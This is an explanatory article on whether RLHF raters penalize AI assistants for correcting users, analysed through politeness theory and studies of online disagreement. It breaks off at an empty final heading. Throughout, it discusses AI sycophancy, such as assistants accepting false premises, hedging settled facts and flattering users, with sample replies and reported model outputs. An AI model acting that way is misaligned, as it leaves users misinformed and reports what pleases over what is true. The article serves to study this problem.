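# Politeness, face-threat and how raters score AI responses that contradict the user

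## How raters judge responses, and why a correction might lose

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on people's opinions of their answers. A rater reads two or more responses to the same message and marks the better one. Over many thousands of these choices, training shifts the assistant toward the kind of response raters pick. The method works well enough to have become standard, but raters can prefer a response for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. One result is sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with or flatters the user when the facts call for correction.

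People dislike hearing that they are wrong, and most learn early to avoid saying it bluntly to others. Raters may therefore mark down a correction because it comes across as rude or unhelpful, and an assistant trained on their choices may learn to leave users' errors uncorrected. If so, gentler wording might fix the problem. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Whether they hold may also depend on who the raters are.

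### From a choice to a trained assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. Every ranking breaks down into pairs, so four responses yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. These pairs, each marked with the preferred response, make up a preference dataset.

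OpenAI next trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict the winners. It takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). Training adjusts it until the gap between two responses' numbers matches the odds that a rater will choose one over the other:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Suppose raters compare a correction with a response that agrees with the user, and they choose the agreeable response 60% of the time. A reward model that has learned this preference will score the agreeable response about 0.4 higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

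In the last stage, the assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. People don't label anything at this stage, and InstructGPT's 31,000 final-stage prompts came with no human judgments. Any bias the reward model has against corrections could therefore spread to questions that no rater saw.

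Developers have since varied this training method. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) mentions direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and AI feedback, where a model does some or all of the rating. Claude 2's reward model was trained on human choices for helpfulness and AI choices for harmlessness, according to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023).

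A bare comparison doesn't record the rater's reason, so a vote against a correction looks the same in the data whether the rater found it rude, thought it false or disliked its length. Most information about how strongly raters felt is lost too. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early Anthropic project, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers say how strongly they preferred a response, then threw out the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. The choices are also noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Random disagreement tends to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a small, consistent dislike of corrections would still skew the results.

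### Four replies to one question

Suppose a user asks how to train the 90% of the brain that people supposedly never use. The premise is a popular myth. An assistant might reply in any of these ways:

- (A) "That's false. People use all of their brain, so there is no idle 90% to train."
- (B) "Thanks for asking, and a lot of people have heard this one. The claim is false, though: people use all of their brain, so there is no idle 90% to train."
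- (C) "The 90% figure may be an oversimplification, and some would question how much of the brain really sits idle. How far training helps probably depends on the person."
- (D) "You can start waking up the other 90% with ten minutes of memory puzzles a day. Learning an instrument and writing with your other hand will reach areas you don't normally use."

A and B are both explicit refutations, because each states outright that the claim is false. B adds thanks and an excuse for the mistake. This is softening, which makes a correction more polite without changing the verdict. C is an example of hedging, which weakens the verdict itself. Removing the added wording shows the difference. Without its first sentence, B matches A nearly word for word. But even without "may be" and "some would question", C only calls the figure an oversimplification, so the user can still think that a good part of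 the brain is idle.

Warmth and firmness can vary separately. C isn't especially warm, but a writer could easily add thanks to it without making it less firm. Any softening has to be directed at the person rather than the claim. "Fascinating theory, but it's false" praises the claim, which a reader may take as partial agreement.

Researchers do not always distinguish softening a correction from hedging it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study that labels individual phrases in model responses in five languages, separates explicit refutation from indirect pushback, and groups softening, qualifiers and hedging under the latter. Its examples of indirect pushback include a Hindi phrase meaning "I would like to correct one small thing" and the English "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". The Hindi phrase makes it clear that a correction is coming, but a reader may not notice that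 the English one is a correction.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues count some hedges as failures. In one example, a user asks for the mechanism by which vaccines cause autism, and the response mentions various theories and says the picture is still debated. They class this as clearly sycophantic because it makes a settled question look open. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the label "accepting framing" for replies like D, which take on the user's assumptions without challenging them.

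Real assistants do write replies like C and D. When a user asked InstructGPT, a 2022 model, why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer but many theories, and offered several. The seven later models in *Pushback in a Haystack* let the error stand in about 35% of their responses to requests for information built on a false statement.

Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT went along with false premises because its training prompts contained few of them. They suspected that it hedged on simple questions because they had instructed labelers to reward epistemic humility. Neither explanation involves anyone taking offence, so such failures don't prove that raters punish corrections.

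### Whose mistake it is

What a rater has at stake in choosing between A and D depends on whether the question was theirs.

A user-rater judges responses in their own conversation. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, typed a message, chose the more helpful and honest of two responses, and continued the chat from there. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' responses, are also user-raters. If a user-rater believes in the idle 90%, reply A contradicts them personally. In politeness theory, this threatens their face, the self-image that a person claims in public, and Cheng and colleagues give pointing out a factual error as an example of such a threat. Paid user-raters who type questions all day may not care much about being wrong in one of them. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their workforce, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the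 data.

A stand-in rater judges as if they had written the user's message. InstructGPT's labelers came close to this, since they worked mostly on prompts from OpenAI's customers and tried to infer what the customer wanted. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, their instructions were to ask which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant". A labeler who winces at reply A is imagining how somebody else would feel, and may be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler's reading of the user's intent can differ from the user's actual intent.

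An outside rater reads a stranger's conversation and judges the assistant in it. In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a user's misconception, with one response that corrected it and another that agreed persuasively. They stress that the crowdworker "is not the user who believes the misconception", and they expected this distance to make the judgments more reliable. It also removes the face-threat that the hypothesis depends on, because the assistant is correcting the user and not the rater. Outside raters can still think the assistant was rude to the user. But users might object to corrections that outside raters accept, and outside raters might dislike a blunt response even if nobody felt threatened by it.

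Sorting a dataset into these positions takes some care. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the crowdworkers behind Anthropic's dataset as choosing "as if they had written the requests", which would make them stand-ins. But Bai and colleagues, who collected the data, report that the crowdworkers did write the requests. The difference matters because a measured preference depends partly on whose judgment researchers ask for, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude from three datasets. Researchers also can't assume that an outsider's reading of a conversation can replace the user's. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) collected ratings of stylistic closeness from both participants in a dialogue and third parties, because it was unclear whether either group's ratings reflect what users prefer.

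### The hypothesis in four claims

The suggestion that raters punish corrections for being rude, and that softer wording helps, contains four claims:

1. Raters see the correction as a face-threat, a slight to the person it corrects.
2. That perception lowers the score.
3. Softening restores the score.
4. The softened reply still corrects, so that the user comes away knowing the claim is false.

A preference for D over A doesn't establish any of them. To learn whether raters see a slight, researchers have to ask them how disrespectful A seemed, separately from how good it was. Ordinary rating data rarely helps with this. InstructGPT's labelers, for example, answered yes-or-no questions about each response, on matters such as invented facts, harmful advice and moral judgments. None of the questions was about rudeness to the user, and the closest was whether the response was inappropriate for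 a customer assistant.

It is hard to show that the slight lowers the score, because a rater who dislikes a response for some other reason may then call it rude. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, studied outside raters' judgments of chats with systems that recommend products or films. They found a strong halo effect, in which ratings of many separate qualities reflected a single overall impression. If the same happens with corrections, a correlation between "rude" and "bad" is little evidence of which judgment came first. A better test is to change the tone while keeping the content fixed, which is why there is both an A and a B.

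Whether softening a correction restores its score depends on which reply it is compared with. A softened correction might beat a blunt one and still lose to a false reply. Softening would then have recovered part of the penalty, but training would still favour the false reply.

The last claim has to be tested differently, by asking the user afterwards how much of the brain people use. C is the danger here because raters may well prefer it to A, and an assistant trained on that preference would drift toward replies that score well but leave the myth in place.

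### Other reasons for a low score

A correction can also lose without anyone minding its manners.

The rater may share the false belief. A rater who thinks most of the brain is idle will read A as a factual error and D as sound advice.

If the rater cannot check which reply is correct, the more convincing one has the advantage. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and report that the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

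The rater may take helpfulness to mean doing what the user asked, and only D supplies the exercises the user asked for. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness above truthfulness when they judged training data, but their instructions for the final evaluations reversed this order and called for responses to refute false premises.

Or the rater may be reacting to length and style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studies such biases in reward models and isolates them by rewriting responses, for instance by making a vague response more concrete while keeping its length about the same.

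Comparing A with the softer B helps separate some of these explanations from the social one. A rater who believes the myth should reject both for the same reason. A rater who wanted exercises should also reject both, but might accept A if it ended with sound advice on improving memory. Length is harder to separate from politeness because softening adds words. B is nearly twice as long as A, so an experimenter who found that raters preferred B would have to pad A with neutral text before attributing the preference to politeness.

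## What politeness theory predicts about corrections

The claim that raters punish corrections for being rude rests on an older idea that people present an image of themselves when they talk, and that contradiction damages it. Sociologists and linguists have developed this idea since the 1950s, and their work explains why a flat "That's false" might sting and what speakers usually do about it. But it describes two people talking to each other, and a rater is often neither of them.

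### Face and contradiction

The sociologist Erving Goffman took "face", as in losing face, from an everyday expression of Chinese origin and made it a technical term. His *On Face-Work* (1955) defines it as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in a particular encounter. Ho (1976) reads this as the respect someone expects on one occasion, unlike a lasting trait such as self-esteem. A person who idly asks a chatbot about the unused 90% of the brain has little face at stake in the answer, but has more at stake after spending three messages explaining the theory.

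Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson turned the idea into a theory of politeness, which they published in 1978 and expanded into a book in 1987. They split face into two wants. Positive face is the wish for others to approve of one's self-image and wants, and negative face is the wish to act freely, without imposition. Some utterances inherently conflict with one or the other, and Brown and Levinson called these face-threatening acts. Contradicting people threatens their positive face because it implies that they are wrong or misguided. Brown and Levinson list it alongside criticism, complaints and ridicule. Orders and advice threaten negative face because they press the hearer to do something. Reply A, the blunt refutation, threatens only positive face. If it had also told the user to take up running instead, it would have threatened both.

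The user doesn't have to assert anything for this to happen. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, give the example of Peter, who asks Mary how old the king of France is. If Mary objects that France has no king, she shows Peter that he wrongly took something for granted. If she makes up a number, she spares his feelings, but he will conclude that she also believes France has a king. Leaving an error alone therefore tends to confirm it. Reply D, which offers exercises for waking up the idle 90%, has this effect.

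Researchers can apply these categories to real conversations fairly consistently. Dutt, Joshi and Rosé (2020), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, labelled 296 online chats in which one crowdworker tried to persuade another to give money to a charity. They counted contradicting the other person as an attack on positive face, and agreeing as a boost to it. After five revisions of the scheme, two of the researchers agreed closely on the labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Attacks on the persuader's positive face, including doubts about the charity, made up 10.7% of the utterances of people who gave nothing and 4.4% of the utterances of donors. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because people who don't want to donate have more reason to voice doubts, and the figures don't show whether any persuader felt slighted.

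Two other scholars described the same reluctance to disagree, but without using the concept of face. The linguist Geoffrey Leech proposed six maxims of politeness in 1983, one of which is to minimise disagreement and maximise agreement. He claimed only that people are much more direct when they agree than when they disagree. In 1984 Anita Pomerantz, who studied ordinary conversations turn by turn, found that people usually agreed promptly and in plain words, but usually delayed disagreement with a pause, a "well" or a partial agreement. Studies that Lachenmaier and colleagues cite found that speakers in various cultures avoid open contradiction.

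In speech, the delay before a disagreement warns the listener that it is coming. An assistant's written reply has no such pause, so any softening has to come from the words.

### Five ways to handle an error

Brown and Levinson set out five options for a speaker who might threaten somebody's face. They expected speakers to move down the list as the threat grows.

| Strategy | What the speaker does | Reply about the idle 90% |
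|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | States the point with no cushioning | A: "That's false. People use all of their brain..." |
| Positive politeness | Shows approval, interest or solidarity | B: thanks the user, adds that many people have heard the claim, then calls it false |
| Negative politeness | Avoids imposing, through hedges, apology or distance | C: "may be an oversimplification" |
| Off record | Hints, and leaves the hearer to work it out | "Brain scans show activity throughout the brain, even during sleep." |
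| No face-threatening act | Leaves the point out | D: gives exercises for the idle 90% |

In Brown and Levinson's theory, people can speak baldly, with no softening, without being rude when the matter is urgent, when they are working on a task together, or when the hearer benefits, as in "Your headlights are on!" The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that softening always helps. A user who is about to mix bleach with another cleaner, or who wants to know why a program crashes, may prefer a blunt reply.

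The list also doesn't separate softening from hedging. Apologies and hedges both belong to negative politeness, but "Sorry to spoil the plan, but the 90% figure is false" states the correction in full, while "perhaps" weakens it. Positive politeness includes thanks and jokes, which can leave a correction intact, and avoiding disagreement, which may remove it. A researcher who finds that raters like "polite" corrections has therefore learned little without specifying the kind of politeness. Brown and Levinson ranked strategies by how well they protect the hearer, without considering accuracy. The reply at the bottom of the list protects the user's face the most and leaves the myth uncorrected. Cheng and colleagues similarly define sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face.

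### How much is at stake

To predict which strategy a speaker will choose, Brown and Levinson added up three quantities. Lumer and Buschmeier (2022), in *Perception of Power and Distance in Human-Human and Human-Robot Role-Based Relations*, quote their formula for the weight of a face-threatening act x:

W(x) = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R(x)

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition or slight the act is in that culture and situation. The greater the act's weight, the more the speaker should soften it.

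Suppose each quantity runs from 1 to 5, and an assistant is correcting two users who believe in the idle 90%. One is a novice who has just heard the figure on a podcast. The other is a psychology lecturer who has put it in a slide. Both are strangers to the assistant, so D is 4 for each. The novice can close the chat or complain, which gives a P of 3. The lecturer can also pass judgment on the assistant's competence, which might raise P to 4. The largest difference is in R, because the novice has claimed no knowledge of the subject and the lecturer teaches it for a living. With illustrative values of 1 and 4:

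- Novice: W = 4 + 3 + 1 = 8
- Lecturer: W = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12

An assistant that followed human manners would give the novice reply A or B and give the lecturer something closer to C. That would be unfortunate, because the lecturer is about to repeat the error to students. If weight predicts how much a correction hurts, experts who rate their own conversations should mark down blunt corrections in their field more than novices do. But the lecturer also has more to gain from learning of the mistake before class, and Brown and Levinson allow bluntness that serves the hearer. The formula has no separate term for this benefit, so a researcher would have to lower R to include it.

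Roles also affect whether an act threatens face. Dutt and colleagues point out that a teacher who sets homework does not threaten students' negative face, however reluctant the students are, because setting homework is part of the job. A user who asks an assistant to find the mistakes in an essay gives it a similar right to make corrections, but someone who asks for brain exercises does not, at least not explicitly.

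The values may also change when the speaker is a machine. Lumer and Buschmeier asked 88 people to rate authority and closeness in fictional relationships using sliders. Half the participants rated pairs of people, and the other half rated a person paired with a robot. Overall, participants gave people more power over robots than over humans in similar roles, and rated robots as more distant. Both differences add to the weight of a robot's correction. A colleague's correction of the novice might score 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, compared with 8 for the assistant's. On this reasoning, machines should soften their corrections more than people do. The gap wasn't significant for robots in public roles, such as a parking inspector, where participants gave people little power over the robot. How bluntly an assistant can speak may therefore depend on whether users see it as a servant or an authority.

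The formula has no units, and anyone can adjust its three numbers after the fact to fit whatever the speaker said. It works better as a list of things to vary in an experiment than as a measurement.

### Truth, kindness and appearances

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a model that makes numerical predictions. In their scenarios, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann, who knows about poetry, how good it was. Ann privately rates it between zero and three hearts. She can say that it was, or wasn't, terrible, bad, good or amazing, which makes eight possible utterances. The model assumes that she weighs three goals and subtracts a small cost for longer utterances:

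U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pres · U_pres − cost

The informational part, U_inf, is the logarithm of the probability Bob gives to the true rating after hearing Ann. The social part, U_soc, is the average number of hearts he will think he earned. The self-presentational part, U_pres, depends on what he concludes about Ann, for instance that she was trying to be both honest and kind. The three weights set how much each goal counts. Ann is more likely to choose an utterance with a higher total, but she doesn't always choose the best one.

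To calculate U_pres, the model has to include Bob's reasoning about Ann. If she calls the poem amazing, he can't tell whether it was good or she was being nice. If she calls it terrible, it probably was, and she probably wasn't trying to spare him. "It wasn't terrible" suggests that she cares about his feelings but won't lie outright.

In the experiment, 202 people read such scenarios and chose what Ann would say if she wanted to be informative, to be kind, or both. When the poem was bad and she wanted both, they chose more negated phrases such as "it wasn't terrible" than when she wanted only one. The full model explained 97% of the variation in their choices. A version with only the informational goal explained 83%, and one with only the social goal explained 22%. A version without self-presentation explained 92%, but only the full model reproduced the strong preference for "not terrible"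 and "not bad" after the worst poems. In a comparison that penalises extra flexibility, the full model was favoured over the next best version by a factor of at least 50,000.

Even when Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, the fitted weight on making Bob feel good was only 0.11, compared with 0.36 for being informative and 0.54 for self-presentation. This suggests that much apparent kindness is concern about how one comes across. Training on ratings could give an AI assistant a similar incentive by rewarding replies that seem considerate, even though the assistant has no personal reputation to protect.

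A simplified case, with invented numbers, shows how a speaker who values truth can still end up hedging. It leaves out self-presentation and the cost of words, and the speaker has only replies A and C to choose from:

U = φ ln P(truth | utterance) + (1 − φ)V

Here φ is the weight on information, P is the probability that the user gives to the truth after reading the reply, and V is how good the reply makes them feel, from 0 to 1. *The alignment model of indirect communication* gives the same kind of two-part formula in a general account of politeness models. Suppose the refutation gives P = 0.95 and V = 0, while the hedge gives P = 0.4 and V = 1:

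- U(A) = φ ln 0.95 ≈ −0.05φ
- U(C) = φ ln 0.4 + (1 − φ) ≈ 1 − 1.92φ

The hedge and the refutation score equally when φ is about 0.54. The speaker hedges below that value and refutes above it. At φ = 0.5, the hedge scores 0.04 and the refutation −0.03, while at φ = 0.7 the hedge scores −0.34 and the refutation −0.04. The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that C leaves the user at 0.4, which only experiments on how people read hedges can check.

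Reply B softens the correction with thanks and an excuse. If these raise V to 0.3 without changing P, B beats A whenever φ is below 1. But C, the hedge, still beats B when φ is below about 0.45, a narrower range than the one in which it beats A.

Softening scores lower in Yoon and colleagues' own model, where V can't be chosen freely because social value comes entirely from what the listener ends up believing about their performance. If being right about the brain question is worth 1 and being wrong is worth 0, reply A has a social value of 0.05 and reply C has 0.6, so the hedge wins only when φ is below about 0.39. Reply B has the same social value as A, since thanking users doesn't change what they believe about the brain. In this model, B's extra words can help only through self-presentation, by making the speaker look kind. The model therefore explains hedges well, since they trade accuracy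 for comfort, but it explains little about courtesy that doesn't reduce accuracy. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their eight utterances leave out many options real speakers have, such as "It's hard to write a good poem".

The model describes what speakers say, so applying it to raters requires assuming that raters favour what a speaker with their own priorities would say. The experiment didn't test this, because participants chose Ann's words and nobody rated them as Bob. Even if the assumption holds, raters may lack the knowledge that the speaker has. Ann knows how good the poem was, but Bob doesn't. A user-rater who believes that 90% of the brain is idle is in Bob's position. They can't credit reply A for bringing them closer to the truth unless it has already convinced them, so they could care a great deal about accuracy and still choose C.

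In a later study, *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) did ask people to compare replies. They gave language models the same scenarios, first with the eight fixed phrases and then with free wording. The larger models reproduced the human preference for "wasn't terrible", but sometimes kept softening when told simply to be informative. A separate group of 156 people then compared the freely worded replies and preferred the models' replies to the human ones in 66% of trials, with the largest lead when the goal was to be informative. The replies differed in much besides politeness, so the result doesn't show that evaluators were rewarding tact.

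The examples in a conference version, Zhao and Hawkins's *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, are less reassuring about accuracy. Aiming to be both honest and kind about a poem worth zero hearts, one person wrote "You are talented" and recommended more effort. A model praised the effort and potential, then added that "the rhythm and flow could use some improvement". The poet would not learn from either reply that the poem had earned the lowest possible rating.

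Zhao and Hawkins also found that the models relied heavily on hedging and distance, even where people would build rapport. They warn that users may not know whether a hedge signals a real reservation or is just how the model usually writes. A hedge in a correction may therefore tell the user less if the assistant hedges everything.

### Disagreement that offends nobody

Brown and Levinson treat contradiction as inherently face-threatening. The linguists Miriam Locher and Maria Sifianou have argued that disagreement is not always impolite, and that its effect depends on the setting and on what the people involved expect. Friends argue for fun, and a mathematician who circulates a proof hopes that someone will find any gap before a journal does, so a vague or flattering response would disappoint them.

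Norms can differ even from one online group to another. *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, a study of politeness and rudeness in online communities, found that politeness tripled the number of replies in some technical groups, while rudeness drew more replies in some political ones. Replies don't necessarily signal approval, because a rude post may attract them by making people angry. Still, the result is evidence that bluntness isn't penalised equally everywhere.

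Brown and Levinson offered their theory as universal, but critics have questioned both its concepts and its reach across cultures. The finding that speakers in various cultures avoid open contradiction supports part of the claim, though these speakers could still disagree about whether thanks, an apology or a hint is the proper way to handle an error. Yoon and colleagues suggest that cultures may differ in how much weight they give to each goal. If so, a reward model trained on one country's raters might favor that country's manners even in responses to users elsewhere.

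Rudick and McGeough (2019), in *Toward a Performative Understanding of Politeness*, review challenges to three of the theory's foundations: its reliance on speakers' intentions, its use of the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people cooperate in conversation, and its version of Goffman's face. The challenge about intention matters most for assistants, because Brown and Levinson explain politeness by what a speaker is trying to do, and it is unclear what, if anything, a language model is trying to do when it thanks someone. Convention may explain more. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* presents a model in which polite speech combines strategy with what a community expects. "Thanks for asking" might then please raters because it is customary, though it might also irritate them if repeated too often.

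Helen Spencer-Oatey's rival theory distinguishes threats to face from threats to people's social rights and to their goals in the conversation. Brown and Levinson's framework tends to merge these. Reply A frustrated the goal of the user who wanted brain exercises, whether or not they felt diminished. If the user then calls the reply rude, a researcher might record a face-threat when the complaint was really about the missing exercises.

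### Whether a machine can threaten face

Bar-Or and colleagues argue that "face" is too strong a concept for human-computer interaction, according to Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024) in *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*. Kaptelinin and colleagues concede that this may be true of websites and ordinary applications, but think the concept fits social robots better. A chatbot falls somewhere between the two, because it has no body but can hold a conversation and tell users they are mistaken.

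The hypothesis about raters requires only that users feel diminished when a machine corrects them, whether or not the machine has face of its own. Experiments have found that people behave politely towards computers, as *Etiquette Equality* describes, and some researchers conclude that people apply social habits to machines without thinking. This well-known evidence is less relevant to the hypothesis than it first appears, because people could be polite to a computer without feeling hurt when it corrects them.

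Some evidence suggests that people expect little tact from machines. In *Should robots be polite?*, Lumer and Buschmeier (2023) interviewed 17 German speakers about politeness between people, then revealed a humanlike talking robot and asked what they expected of it. Participants mostly expected the robot to use polite language in a functional, rule-based way, without the socially motivated tact they look for in people. If users feel the same about chatbots, reply A should cause little offence because they wouldn't expect it to be tactful.

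These interviews took place in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and most of the participants were students. Participants also described their expectations, which may be a poor guide to how they would react. The same paper cites studies in which people found polite robots more likeable, persuasive or trustworthy, so people may respond to politeness from a machine even if they say they don't need it.

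The kind of politeness may matter as well. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) studied what robots should say when they refuse a request. People found direct, formal language more effective and appropriate than indirect, informal language. Refusing a request is different from correcting a belief, and because the comparison changes directness and formality together, it can't show which one helped. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a machine has to be indirect to be polite.

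A chat with an assistant is usually private. Brown and Levinson define face as a public self-image, and a user who makes a mistake alone with a chatbot has no audience. Goffman's essay on face, as reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (1982), includes "mediated contact" in its opening, so he did not require people to meet in person. But he was describing a social world in which other people form an opinion of you. Users who don't think a chatbot holds opinions of them may feel no loss of face.

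### What follows for an outside rater

Reply A doesn't threaten an outside rater's own face, so politeness theory gives no reason to expect outside raters to prefer agreement for its own sake. If they do, another explanation is more likely, such as that they also believe the myth.

Outside raters can still notice the slight. The researchers who labelled the charity conversations were outsiders too, and they largely agreed about which remarks attacked someone's face. Whether onlookers hold such a remark against the speaker may depend on whether they think it was deserved. Kaptelinin and colleagues had 24 students sit as customers while a robot waiter served a researcher playing another customer. The two followed scripts that covered every combination of polite and rude behaviour. The students generally judged the rude robot negatively, but they commonly found its behaviour fairer and more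 justifiable when the customer had been rude first. In one script the robot asks a customer "are you blind?", which is far harsher than a blunt correction, so the size of the reaction is a poor guide to how raters would react to reply A. Still, the pattern suggests that outside raters would forgive a curt answer more readily if the user had been hostile than if the user had been polite.

An outside rater who knows the facts is also closer to Ann's position than to Bob's. They can see that reply A leaves the user better informed, and they can credit it without having to accept that they were wrong themselves. For both reasons, outside raters should rate blunt corrections higher than the people who receive them do, and a study with only outside raters could underestimate how much users mind being corrected bluntly.

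The theory is least clear about stand-in raters, who have to imagine the distance, the power and the seriousness of the slight. Lumer and Buschmeier's participants also had to use their imagination when they rated power and distance, because they were judging fictional relationships from the outside.

An experiment could separate a general dislike of bluntness from personal offence by showing replies A and B to users who hold the mistaken belief and to outsiders who know it is false. If the two groups prefer B by the same margin, a general dislike of bluntness would be enough to explain the result. A larger margin among the users would suggest that the correction also felt personal, though the experimenter would first have to check that the users had accepted the correction as true.

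## How people judge disagreement between people

Researchers have studied how people contradict each other on Wikipedia, on Twitter, at work and at home. In most of these studies, either strangers or the person addressed judged how polite a remark sounded, but not both. AI companies collect both kinds of judgment, so it matters which kind a result is based on.

### What strangers hear as rude

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, collected politeness ratings for almost 11,000 online requests. The requests came from Wikipedia, where editors ask each other for changes, and from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each had exactly two sentences and ended with a question, so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. Five crowdworkers scored each request on a slider from "very impolite"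 to "very polite". The crowdworkers weren't part of the exchanges, but the researchers told them to treat the requests as emails from a co-worker, so they were closer to stand-ins for the recipient.

The researchers adjusted for workers who scored everything high or low, then averaged the five scores. The resulting scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7. They then searched the Wikipedia requests for particular kinds of wording.

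| Wording | Example | Average politeness | Share in the politest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | "I really appreciate that you've done them" | 0.87 | 78% |
| Compliment | "Nice work so far on your rewrite" | 0.78 | 70% |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 | 53% |
| Hedge | "I suggest we start with" | 0.14 | 28% |
| Opening with "you" | "You've reverted yourself" | −0.30 | 17% |
| "In fact" and similar | "In fact you did link" | −0.38 | 13% |

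Hedged requests scored slightly above average, but the share that ranked in the politest quarter was barely above the 25% expected by chance. Requests that included thanks scored much higher. If corrections work the same way, "Thanks for asking" does more to make reply B sound polite than "may be an oversimplification" does for reply C, and it doesn't change the verdict.

These findings about requests may not apply to disagreement, because asking a favour is different from telling people they are wrong. The researchers also didn't compare versions of the same request with and without a phrase, so each phrase's score partly reflects the rest of the requests containing it. For example, "In fact you did link" contradicts the other editor, and annotators may have disliked the contradiction more than the words "in fact".

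Outsiders also agree less about mild cases than about extreme ones. All five annotators leaned the same way on 62% of the least polite quarter of the Wikipedia requests and 51% of the politest quarter, but on only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters. Most corrections from an AI assistant are probably mild, so outside raters may disagree about whether a given one is rude.

Soubki, Choi and Rambow (2024) studied disagreement directly in *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness*. Two of the researchers labelled 1,850 sentences from discussions between Wikipedia editors according to whether each sentence threatened or supported somebody's face. They agreed reasonably well on the 100 sentences that both labelled (a kappa of 0.69). The team then trained a language model on the labels, used it to tag about 1.3 million sentences, and compared the tags with politeness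 scores from existing software. All of these judgments came from the researchers or from software, not from the editors being addressed.

Disagreement had little to do with how polite a post sounded. Its correlation was −0.11 with politeness and 0.18 with impoliteness, even though the disagreement category included insults and criticism. Disagreement therefore accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in impoliteness. The true link is probably stronger, because two measurement problems would weaken these correlations: the model often mislabelled disagreement, and the software scored whole posts while the tags applied to single sentences.

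In the same data, 28% of posts by experienced editors counted as polite, compared with 35% of posts by inexperienced editors. The experienced editors were about as willing to disagree, but they thanked people less and apologised less. The difference may therefore come more from missing thanks and apologies than from disagreement.

### Tone in front of an audience

*Do the right thing* (Bode, Vraga and Tully, 2020) reports an experiment that comes close to comparing replies A and B. The researchers showed 610 people a simulated Twitter feed and asked them to read it as if it were their own. The feed included a meme claiming that pasteurizing milk destroys its nutrients. One group saw only the meme. The other three groups also saw two users reply with the facts and links to US health agencies, in a neutral, affirming or insulting tone. The replies addressed the person who had posted the meme,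 so the participants were onlookers, though some may have believed the myth themselves.

Participants then rated their belief in the myth and the incivility of the posts on scales from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant more belief or more incivility.

| Opening of the first reply | Belief in the myth | Incivility of the corrections | Incivility of the original post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4.22 | – | 3.05 |
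| Neutral: "This isn't true." | 3.11 | 2.81 | 3.23 |
| Affirming: "I know it can be super confusing, but this isn't true." | 3.31 | 2.57 | 3.21 |
| Insulting: "Oh come on, don't be stupid." | 3.15 | 4.08 | 3.55 |

Every correction lowered onlookers' belief by about a point, and neither an insult nor sympathy made a significant difference. The second reply added that pasteurized milk is safer, and belief that raw milk is safe also fell by similar amounts in all three groups.

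Tone changed how the corrections came across only when it was insulting. The neutral and affirming openings differ in much the same way as A and B, and onlookers found them about equally civil. Even the insulting version, which went on to call the poster an idiot, scored around the middle of the scale. If outside raters react like these onlookers, a plain "That's false" shouldn't lower an assistant's score much for rudeness. Bode and colleagues caution that their civility question wasn't designed to measure empathy, so the affirming replies may have seemed kinder without seeming more civil.

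The study didn't measure what participants thought of the people who wrote the corrections. Someone can find a reply rude and still respect its author for being right, or lose respect for the author and still believe the facts. Participants did rate the same original post as less civil when insults followed it than when nothing did, so their impression of one message can affect how they judge another. An outside rater who finds one sentence of a response rude might likewise think worse of the rest.

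### From the receiving end

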